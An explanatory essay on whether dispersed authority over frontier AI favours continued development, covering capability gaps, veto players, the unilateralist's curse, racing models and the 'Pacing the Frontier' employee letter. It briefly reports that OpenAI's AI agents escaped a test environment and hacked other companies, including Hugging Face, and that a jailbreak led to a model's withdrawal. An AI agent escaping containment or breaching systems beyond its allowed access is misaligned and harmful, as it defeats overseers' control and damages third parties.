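# Unilateral AI development and collective restraint: whether dispersed authority favours going ahead

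## Who builds frontier AI, who can restrain it, and what the asymmetry is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do that work, most of them in the United States, with Chinese companies some months behind. Proposals to slow it have come from outside critics and, by 2026, from senior staff at the companies. Restraint, in this debate, means deliberately slowing frontier development, placing conditions on it or halting it, whether through a law, an agreement or an actor's own choice.

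Authority over frontier AI is dispersed, meaning that many bodies each hold part of the power to decide and none can restrain the whole field alone. These bodies include companies, American states, Congress, the President, courts, the institutions of the European Union and the Chinese government. Writers on governance call such an arrangement polycentric when the bodies are formally independent of one another. The worry is that it favours going ahead, because one capable company or state can carry on by itself, while slowing down seems to need the agreement of many.

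### The builders and the distance between them

The American companies closest to the frontier are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and xAI also build large models. The main Chinese developers include Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score and records which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 to the end of February 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it and was the first of 17 models to take the lead up to June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and no model after GPT-4 led for 100 days.

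The figure of 17 overstates how often one company passed another, because Epoch counts models rather than companies. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from OpenAI's o1-mini. Epoch also treats any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Still, the leading companies have stayed close together. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Who is ahead also depends on the task. Gemini 4 Carbon kept a narrow lead over Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, 53.9 to 51.4 per cent, according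 to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. It measured the gap each day by counting back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap is six months if the open model must score higher than the one it is catching. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies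 with closed models sometimes hold back their best ones.

Later estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at about 4.4 months in September 2026. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called its report partly advocacy. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises tracking by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who found that most open models arrive two to six months behind. On its release in November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model that was then 64 days old.

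The gaps between countries are somewhat larger. Every model that led Epoch AI's index between 2023 and early 2026 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

On these figures, a leading company that halted alone for two months could well find a rival's model ahead of its own when it resumed. If every American developer stopped, Chinese developers would need something like seven months to reach the level where the Americans had stopped, so the delay would be real but temporary. Even that estimate is shaky, because all the measured lags come from years in which the leaders kept releasing models. Followers might move more slowly without leaders to learn from.

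### Who holds a piece of the power to restrain

The main holders of that power differ a good deal in what they can do without anyone else's help.

| Body | What it can do by itself | Where it depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier company | Delay, limit or abandon its own models | It cannot bind its rivals |
| A US state | Pass laws for companies that do business there | Congress can displace state law (preemption), and courts can strike it down |
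| Congress | Pass statutes for the whole country | Both chambers must agree, and the President must sign unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto |
| The President | Direct federal agencies to use powers they already have | New powers need a statute, and courts can block an order |
| Courts | Suspend or void a rule | Somebody must first bring a case |
| EU institutions | The European Commission proposes laws and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | The Parliament and the Council of member governments must both approve a new law |
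| China's central government | Direct companies within its jurisdiction | It has no authority over American developers |

Two terms from political science describe the right-hand column. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a proposal. For example, the American President is a veto player, and a bill's arrival on the President's desk is a veto point. One veto player may control several veto points, as the Senate does through its committees and floor votes.

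A default rule determines whether an activity may go ahead or must wait for permission when nobody has made a decision about it. New medicines must wait for a regulator to approve them, while most software may be sold until someone forbids it.

A case from June 2026 followed the software pattern. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and three days later the US government forced the company to make it unavailable after a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) came to light, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* in the newsletter thezvi. The order restrained only one company, and other developers carried on. About a month later Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which Chen (2026), in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, took as a sign of how fast Chinese open models were closing in on the best American systems. Anthropic's own development work also continued, and it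 released Fable 5.2 in November.

Companies can also restrain themselves. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to security customers it has approved, PYMNTS reported, and Anthropic reserves Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards, for organisations that pass its checks. These limits control who may use a model but don't slow the development of the next one, and many of the people building these models say they feel unable to slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the statement's central point as the pressure on every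 company and country not to slow down on its own.

The signatures are good evidence of how insiders see their position, but weaker evidence that they want to slow down. The statement calls for the ability to slow development, but not for a pause. One signatory from Google wrote that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking.

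The obstacles are greater between states. Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers cooperation on AI close to impossible at present. The United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. Either country can therefore block any treaty meant to cover both. Negotiating through the United Nations lets more states block an agreement, because the organisation works by consensus, which usually produces a weak text.

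### Best shot and weakest link

Economists have a precise way to state the asymmetry. A public good benefits everyone in a community, including those who did nothing to provide it. The traditional assumption was that the amount available is the sum of what the members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible and matter in practice. Write xᵢ for the contribution of member i and X for the amount that everyone enjoys. Then:

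- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). Think of a dike around an island, where each household maintains its own stretch. The lowest stretch decides whether the island floods, so every household in effect has a veto over everyone's safety.
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). Think of several laboratories looking for a cure. One success is enough, and the failures of the others do not matter.

The frontier of AI follows the best-shot rule by definition, because it is the highest capability level that any developer reaches. If developer i reaches level xᵢ, the frontier is max xᵢ. Suppose each developer could reach the same level C at full effort, and let its restraint be the distance it stays below that level, rᵢ = C − xᵢ. The restraint of the frontier is then C − max xᵢ, which equals min rᵢ, so restraint follows the weakest-link rule. If four developers stop completely and a fifth goes all the way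 to C, the frontier still reaches C.

The formula is too strict in giving everyone the same C. A developer without the chips or staff to get near the frontier cannot undo the restraint of those already there. Slowing the frontier requires the cooperation of every developer close to it, a much smaller group than everyone who trains models.

Weakest-link problems are also less hopeless than they sound. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) argued that free riding, or leaving the work to others, should be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, and their laboratory experiments strongly confirmed this. A household that neglects its stretch of a dike gets flooded itself, whereas a laboratory seeking a cure can wait for another to find it.

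This result probably doesn't carry over very far to AI. It concerns people who gain from the good in question, and some developers doubt that restraint is a good at all. Free riding also doesn't hold back frontier development the way it might hold back the search for a cure, because a company that builds the best model can sell access to it and keep much of the reward.

### Five actors with a 10 per cent chance each

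Take five actors, each able to go ahead alone with some step that the others oppose, and give each a 10 per cent chance of doing so. Each then holds back with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, all five hold back with probability 0.9⁵, about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41 per cent.

With ten such actors it would be 65 per cent. The probability rises because there are more chances for someone to act, even though no individual is more reckless. The same arithmetic underlies what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which a group tends to act too often because each member can act alone.

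The assumption of independence is doubtful for AI developers, who read the same research, watch one another's releases and in several cases answer to the same government. The chance that at least one of the five goes ahead would fall to 10 per cent if they all always made the same choice, and rise to 50 per cent if no two ever went ahead together. Fear that a competitor will go ahead may also raise each actor's own chance above 10 per cent.

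The result also depends on the default rule. In the example, each actor may proceed on its own authority. If the step instead needed permission from all five, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, it would go ahead with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Authority is spread over five actors in both versions, and each is just as likely to say yes.

### Three claims that often run together

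The complaint that dispersed authority favours AI development combines three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A single developer is able to continue building frontier AI even if others stop. The small gaps between developers' capabilities support this claim, at least while each developer can still buy what it needs. Nvidia and TSMC, which supply the chips, are possible chokepoints because there are so few suppliers that one of them could withhold an essential input.

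How many actors must cooperate to restrain AI depends on what is being restrained. Taking Fable 5 off the market required only one government and one company, but slowing the whole frontier for more than a few months would require every developer near it, and so in practice both the United States and China.

The claim that dispersed authority is the cause is the hardest to establish, because the number of developers is separate from the number of bodies that can stop them. If the US and China each gave one official complete power over AI, neither country would have any domestic veto points, but each official would still have to worry about the other. In a country with one developer and 20 veto points, the legislature might never pass a law, but the company could still end development there by deciding to stop.

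People disagree about whether spreading authority over many bodies itself works against restraint, or whether the trouble comes from having several capable developers and a default rule that lets them proceed. Some argue that dispersal does favour going ahead, since any capable actor can continue while each veto point gives opponents of restraint another place to block it. Others reply that dispersal can also produce restraint, because a state, regulator, court or company can act where a central authority would not. Some also hold that restraint should be hard to impose, so that a government cannot halt useful work on weak evidence or for its own advantage.

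## The view that dispersed authority favours continued development

Two arguments support this view. The argument from error is that, with enough developers, one of them is bound to misjudge the danger and take a step that everyone should have avoided. The argument from incentives is that a developer may understand the danger and go ahead anyway, because a rival would otherwise get there first. The employees who signed the statement on pacing AI research describe their companies as being in much the same position.

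### The unilateralist's curse

The earlier example of five actors relied on the assumption that each had a 10 per cent chance of going ahead. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed how honest mistakes could produce such a chance.

Suppose any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. All the members care only about the common good, and each will act only if they think the action would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each member estimates it privately, some too high and others too low. The action happens if even one member's estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome.

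One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Call the true value of the act V\*, and let each agent's estimate be V\* + d, where d is a random error, independent of everyone else's. F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. If the act is harmful, V\* is negative, and an agent approves of it by mistake only when d is greater than −V\*. The probability of that is 1 − F(−V\*). All N agents avoid the mistake with probability F(−V\*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

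P = 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ.

Bostrom and colleagues assumed that agents' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that the act has a value of −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single agent would then wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so rises to 29 per cent with two agents, about 50 per cent with four, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten.

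A mistake is also less likely when the harm is larger. With five agents, the chance falls to 11 per cent if V\* is −2, and to less than 1 per cent if it is −3. The curse is therefore worst when the harm is small compared with people's uncertainty about it. Experts disagree widely about the danger of AI, so the curse is more than a minor worry there. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says they disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent.

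The number of agents is also unclear. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the first project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks, would be so expensive that only well-resourced states with AI companies, data centres and chip factories could attempt it. If only two states qualified, the chance of a mistake in the example would be 29 per cent, half the chance with five agents.

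The curse also assumes, more questionably, that the act has the same value whoever does it. This is roughly true of publishing a dangerous model's weights, since anyone can then copy them, but less true of building the model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than American ones, as Willison (2026) reported, so he clearly thinks it matters who builds them. The curse therefore fits individual steps such as publication better than frontier development as a whole.

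### The principle of conformity and Armstrong's reply

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which someone who is acting for the common good and could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting.

One way to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Sharing can be slow, and people who have heard the same facts often still disagree. It can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent if the dangerous act is releasing the information.

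Agents who can't consult the others can still adjust for the fact that others could also act. At an auction, the winner has probably overestimated the item's value, so a careful bidder offers less than their estimate. In the same way, an agent can ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had rated it lower. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an agent's estimate should be before they act, assuming the act's true value is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An agent who is the only one able to act can go ahead on any estimate above zero, but one in a group of two should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and one in a group of four only on an estimate above 1.

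The members can also keep their own opinions and leave the decision to one member or a vote. Even a rule that only the tallest member may act would remove the bias, since that person is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. A majority vote is better, because one extreme estimate can't determine the result. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed by consensus to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

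Obeying the law can have the same effect, but only if one law covers everyone who could act. If every developer defers to its own government, the government most optimistic about the work will probably allow it.

The principle may also have drawbacks. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas pointed out that it would help already powerful groups to coordinate. Society may be better off, for instance, if the bosses of a criminal cartel keep abandoning one another. They also conceded that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past.

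The bigger difficulty for AI companies is that the principle relies on goodwill. Agents who care only about the common good lose nothing by giving way to the majority, but a company that did so could lose its customers to one that didn't.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that existing institutions often keep the curse under control. Most cities could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the stratosphere, yet nobody expects a city to do so over the rest of the world's objections, because countries are used to negotiating about such things. Similarly, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development, because many later stages are designed to test whether it is dangerous.

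Armstrong expected the curse to matter most where protections like these are missing, such as in cases involving small chances of extreme disaster, poorly regulated areas or new technologies. He thought future AI combined all three.

Some protections have appeared since Armstrong wrote. The US government's order against Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that officials can undo one company's decision within days. But the order came after the release, whereas drug trials take place before a drug goes on sale. The order also didn't stop Anthropic from developing later models. His reply is therefore more reassuring about the sale of AI models than about their development.

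### Racing to the precipice

Nobody in the model of the unilateralist's curse gains by being first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies a race in which being first matters a great deal.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

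A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Skill outweighs risk-taking more when the maximum capability μ is large, because teams then usually differ so much in skill that cutting precautions gains them little.

The simplest case is one in which the teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. They all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team has also added ε to the risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain and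 the cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If μ is en or more, they take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which everybody knows everybody's. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
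|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent.

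Less enmity always lowers the risk. When five teams know nobody's capability, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60 per cent to 20. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Merging would also reduce the number of teams. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI similarly promises to stop competing with a project and start helping it if the project shares OpenAI's values and concern for safety and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

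A more surprising finding is that the race is always safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Frontier companies know a lot about each other's capabilities because they publish benchmark results with each release, and the gaps between them are small.

The model has one large limitation as an explanation of why development continues, which is that its teams can choose how carefully to build but not whether to build. If teams could withdraw, some would and others would not. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and enmity and μ are both 0.5, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and staying in the race has an expected value of 0.375. If one team openly withdrew, the other would have no reason to skimp on precautions because it would have no rival. The team that withdrew could then count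 on the other's safe success, which it values at 0.5, so it would do better by leaving. With an enmity of 1, the other team's success would be worth nothing to it, and it would stay in the race.

People who argue from incentives usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) claims that everyone would gain from restraint, even the present leaders, because a winner who has hurried is as likely as anyone else to lose control of the result. But the example of the two teams shows that carrying on isn't always each side's best choice, because that depends on how much each fears the other's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise questions whether pausing is against a state's interests, and suggests that self-interest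 could lead countries towards a moratorium.

The same paper reports a counterexample from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Soon afterwards Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to build superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. This is good evidence that a public appeal won't stop a determined company, but weaker evidence about whether states would break a mutual moratorium, because no such agreement existed.

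Neither argument depends on the other. Everyone in the model of the curse is unselfish, and no team in the racing model needs to be mistaken about the danger. The two can also reinforce each other, as when someone acts out of fear of a rival they have misjudged. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he became afraid that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and Britain's atomic bomb project followed. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

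### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees published their statement, a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may then need "the option to buy time", so the employees want the tools for it developed in advance.

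A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had already called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, following a similar statement from Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Since then, OpenAI had admitted that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the incident seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the companies.

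akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the day of publication. It had 1,134 signatures, of which 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A total of 267 people signed anonymously. By 2 August the number had risen to 1,324, according to Willison. Besides Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, the signatories included Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

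Most employees didn't sign. Thezvi published an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories aren't a representative sample of opinion inside the companies, but many of them are senior enough to know what pressures their employers are under.

They also disagree about much. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic says that he doesn't yet consider the pace of development dangerous. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks that an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, may soon be urgent. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now, whereas Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI is deeply wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the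 companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved. His colleague Luke Drago warns that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI.

Several signatories hoped the letter would help simply by showing everyone who had signed it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in all the companies, and in both China and the United States, know that the others also want to slow down. Learning that rivals are willing to stop should reduce the fear of stopping alone. Information makes things worse in the racing model, but there teams learn how capable their rivals are, not whether they are willing to stop.

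Critics thought the letter was too convenient for its signatories. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Others suspected established companies of trying to keep out new competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained on the day of publication that rival companies' talk was full of "doom", although his own chief AI scientist had signed the letter.

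Sinofsky is right that companies can stop for a while. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A lasting halt would hurt a company much more, because leads over rivals are so short, and it wouldn't stop anyone else. Still, executives have an obvious reason to say that competition leaves them no choice, since it makes others seem responsible for their decision to continue.

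The letter fits the argument from incentives much better than the argument from error, because the signatories think their companies can see the danger and will carry on regardless.

### Many developers or many authorities?

The model of the unilateralist's curse and the racing model both include many capable developers but no regulator, so neither directly shows that five regulators would restrain AI less effectively than one.

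Having more developers can lower risk as well as raise it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a "flipside" of the unilateralist's curse. If one state solves the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and shares the solution, other states are likely to adopt it. More developers would then mean more chances of finding a solution. The racing model is a reason for caution about this argument, because teams under pressure may not adopt a solution that slows them down.

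The mathematics of the curse can be applied to regulators, but the result depends on how they decide. Bostrom and colleagues noted that the problem is reversed when any member of a group can block a proposal, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. The most pessimistic member then decides, so good proposals fail too often. The table below uses the same random errors as before, with a harmful step worth −1 and a beneficial one worth +1.

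| Who can approve the step | Harmful step goes ahead | Beneficial step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five bodies | 58% | more than 99.9% |
| One body with sole authority | 16% | 84% |
| A majority of five bodies | 3% | 97% |
| All five bodies together | 0.01% | 42% |

As in the earlier example of five actors, dispersed authority favours going ahead when any one body can give permission, and favours restraint when all of them must consent.

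The table also provides the best case for blaming dispersed authority. Somebody has to approve any new law or treaty to restrain AI. If a law would be worth +1 and all five bodies must agree to it, they will pass it only 42 per cent of the time. Developers, meanwhile, may build until someone stops them, and a single optimistic developer is enough to continue frontier development. Both rules favour development. If a single body decided alone, the chance of passing the law would double to 84 per cent, but the chance of passing a harmful restriction would rise from almost nothing to 16 per cent. Whether the change looks attractive therefore depends on whether one is more worried about missing a good law or passing a harmful one.

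The case is strongest between countries. If each government alone decides what its own companies may build, the most permissive government can let development continue even if the others restrain theirs, as in the unilateralist's curse. Countries may also be in a race, as "Pacing the Frontier" says they are. Dividing authority among governments therefore favours continued development, at least when each government has a company capable of reaching the frontier.

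Within a country it is harder to separate dispersed authority from other obstacles. Stephanie Chan of Google cited antitrust regulations as a reason coordination is difficult, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI also named antitrust as a problem. Companies that agreed to slow down together could be breaking competition law. But a country with a single, all-powerful AI regulator could have the same law, so the obstacle comes from what the law forbids, not from how many bodies enforce it.

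## The view that dispersed authority can also produce restraint

When more bodies can make decisions about AI, restraint can start in more places. At least one of five governments is more likely to restrict AI than any one of them alone, just as at least one of five actors is more likely to go ahead. But a developer who goes ahead moves the frontier for everyone, while a government's rule directly binds only the companies within its reach. The case for dispersed authority therefore depends on whether one body's restraint can influence others.

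### Acting before there is a treaty

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, questioned a standard theory which predicts that nobody will make sacrifices to prevent a shared harm unless an outside authority forces them to. Field studies and laboratory experiments had found plenty of free riding, but also a surprising number of small and medium-sized groups that cooperated anyway. They cooperated most when members could earn a reputation for keeping their word and believed that most others were doing their part.

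Ostrom therefore wanted cities, states and companies to start cutting greenhouse gas emissions while governments were still negotiating. Many local measures bring local benefits. A family that insulates its house has lower bills, and London's congestion charge made the buses more reliable. Different places can also try different policies and learn from the results. For example, ten American states set up a joint market in emission permits, which provided useful information about how well permit auctions work. Seeing others contribute can also build trust. By 2010 the mayors of 1,026 American cities had joined an agreement to cut emissions by at least 5 per cent from 1990 levels.

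A mayor's promise to cut emissions does not guarantee a cut. Ostrom conceded that these efforts together had not yet produced a major reduction worldwide, and she still thought a treaty was vital.

Her points about learning and trust carry over to AI fairly well. A government that tries out a testing rule shows others what it costs and whether the tests find anything. Her point about local efforts adding up carries over less well. Each tonne of carbon that a city avoids helps a little, whatever its neighbours do, but at the frontier of AI one developer that goes ahead can undo the restraint of the others. Some dangers from AI do add up, so each company's precautions help. A company that keeps its agents from escaping a test environment removes one source of accidents and spares itself an embarrassing breach. But a company that slows down bears most of the loss itself and shares the benefit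 with everyone.

### Slowing down through ordinary choices

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people worried about AI dismissed slowing it because they imagined it would take something like a world government. She used "slowing down" to cover anything that reduces the general pace, moves effort from dangerous work to safer work, or halts one kind of research until it is safe. Even without everyone's agreement, researchers can refuse to do certain work, funders can move their money, journals can delay publication, companies can agree in advance when they would pause, and governments can limit the supply of computing power.

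Grace also pointed out that people already hold back valuable technologies. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of humans, although countries never explicitly coordinated on this and might gain an advantage by going ahead. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace thought many countries could likewise come to regulate AI separately, either because they have similar fears or because they imitate one another.

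Her examples show that restraint is possible, but AI is a harder case than most of them. A country that allowed human cloning would probably wait decades for any advantage, whereas a company can sell a better model as soon as it is ready. The vaccine ban also relied on a default rule that AI developers don't face, and given the number of deaths, the ban is a poor argument for caution.

Grace also used a simple game to show how one side's restraint might lead to the other's. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one unit. If either builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose ten units in a disaster. If they survive, a player who built alone takes the other's ten units, while two builders take nothing from each other. Your expected gains or losses are then:

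| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by doing what the other does, so a player who is sure the other will stop should stop too.

This depends on the chance of disaster, p. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, so it is worthwhile when p is below 45 per cent. If the other player is building, joining in is better than holding back until p reaches 90 per cent. Each player wants to match the other only when p is between those two figures. Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, which on these numbers would make building the best choice whatever the other player did. But she chose the numbers for illustration, and a disaster that killed everyone should surely count for more than ten units. If it counted for 100, building alone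 would stop being worthwhile at a risk of about 8 per cent. One side's restraint can therefore encourage the other's, but only if both take the danger seriously enough.

### Markets that carry their rules abroad

A large market can spread its rules without any such trust. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how the EU's rules spread to other countries without treaties or those countries' cooperation. A company that wants European customers must obey European rules, and may find it cheaper to sell the compliant product everywhere than to make two versions. For instance, Apple and Google adopted the standards of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, worldwide, according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025).

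Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, built on Bradford's work to set out five conditions that make companies likely to follow one market's rules worldwide. The first three are that the market is too valuable to abandon, its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, and its regulator has enough expertise to write workable rules and enforce them. The fourth is that customers keep buying even if the rules make the product more expensive or less useful. The fifth is that making two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere. This is most likely when a rule affects an early stage of design, because a company making two versions would have to develop them side by side.

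The political scientist David Vogel had earlier described a "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set strict limits on car emissions, and other places later tightened theirs. Trade can encourage this, because a manufacturer that already makes clean cars for a strict market has less reason to oppose the same standard at home. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* found evidence of this in developing countries, where exporting cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards was associated with stricter standards at home.

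The effect seems weaker for pollution in general. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found that California's influence was minor at best. One likely reason is that much pollution comes from making things rather than using them. Cars sold in California must meet the state's exhaust limits, but a factory in Ohio doesn't have to meet California's limits on smoke.

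The same distinction matters for AI. A rule about the finished model is like an exhaust limit, while a rule about how fast a company develops models is more like a limit on the factory. Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the EU's AI Act, then only a proposal, to spread to other markets. They thought the most likely to spread were the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, none of which limits how fast models are developed.

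Even these requirements may not spread by themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about whether companies can comply for Europe alone. One argument is that the model stays the same everywhere and only the paperwork changes, so a company can cheaply give Europeans a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to customise for each market.

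Both could be right about different duties. A company can keep its European risk report from American regulators. But if European testing reveals a fault and the company fixes it, the company has little reason to sell the faulty version elsewhere, unless the fix makes the model less useful.

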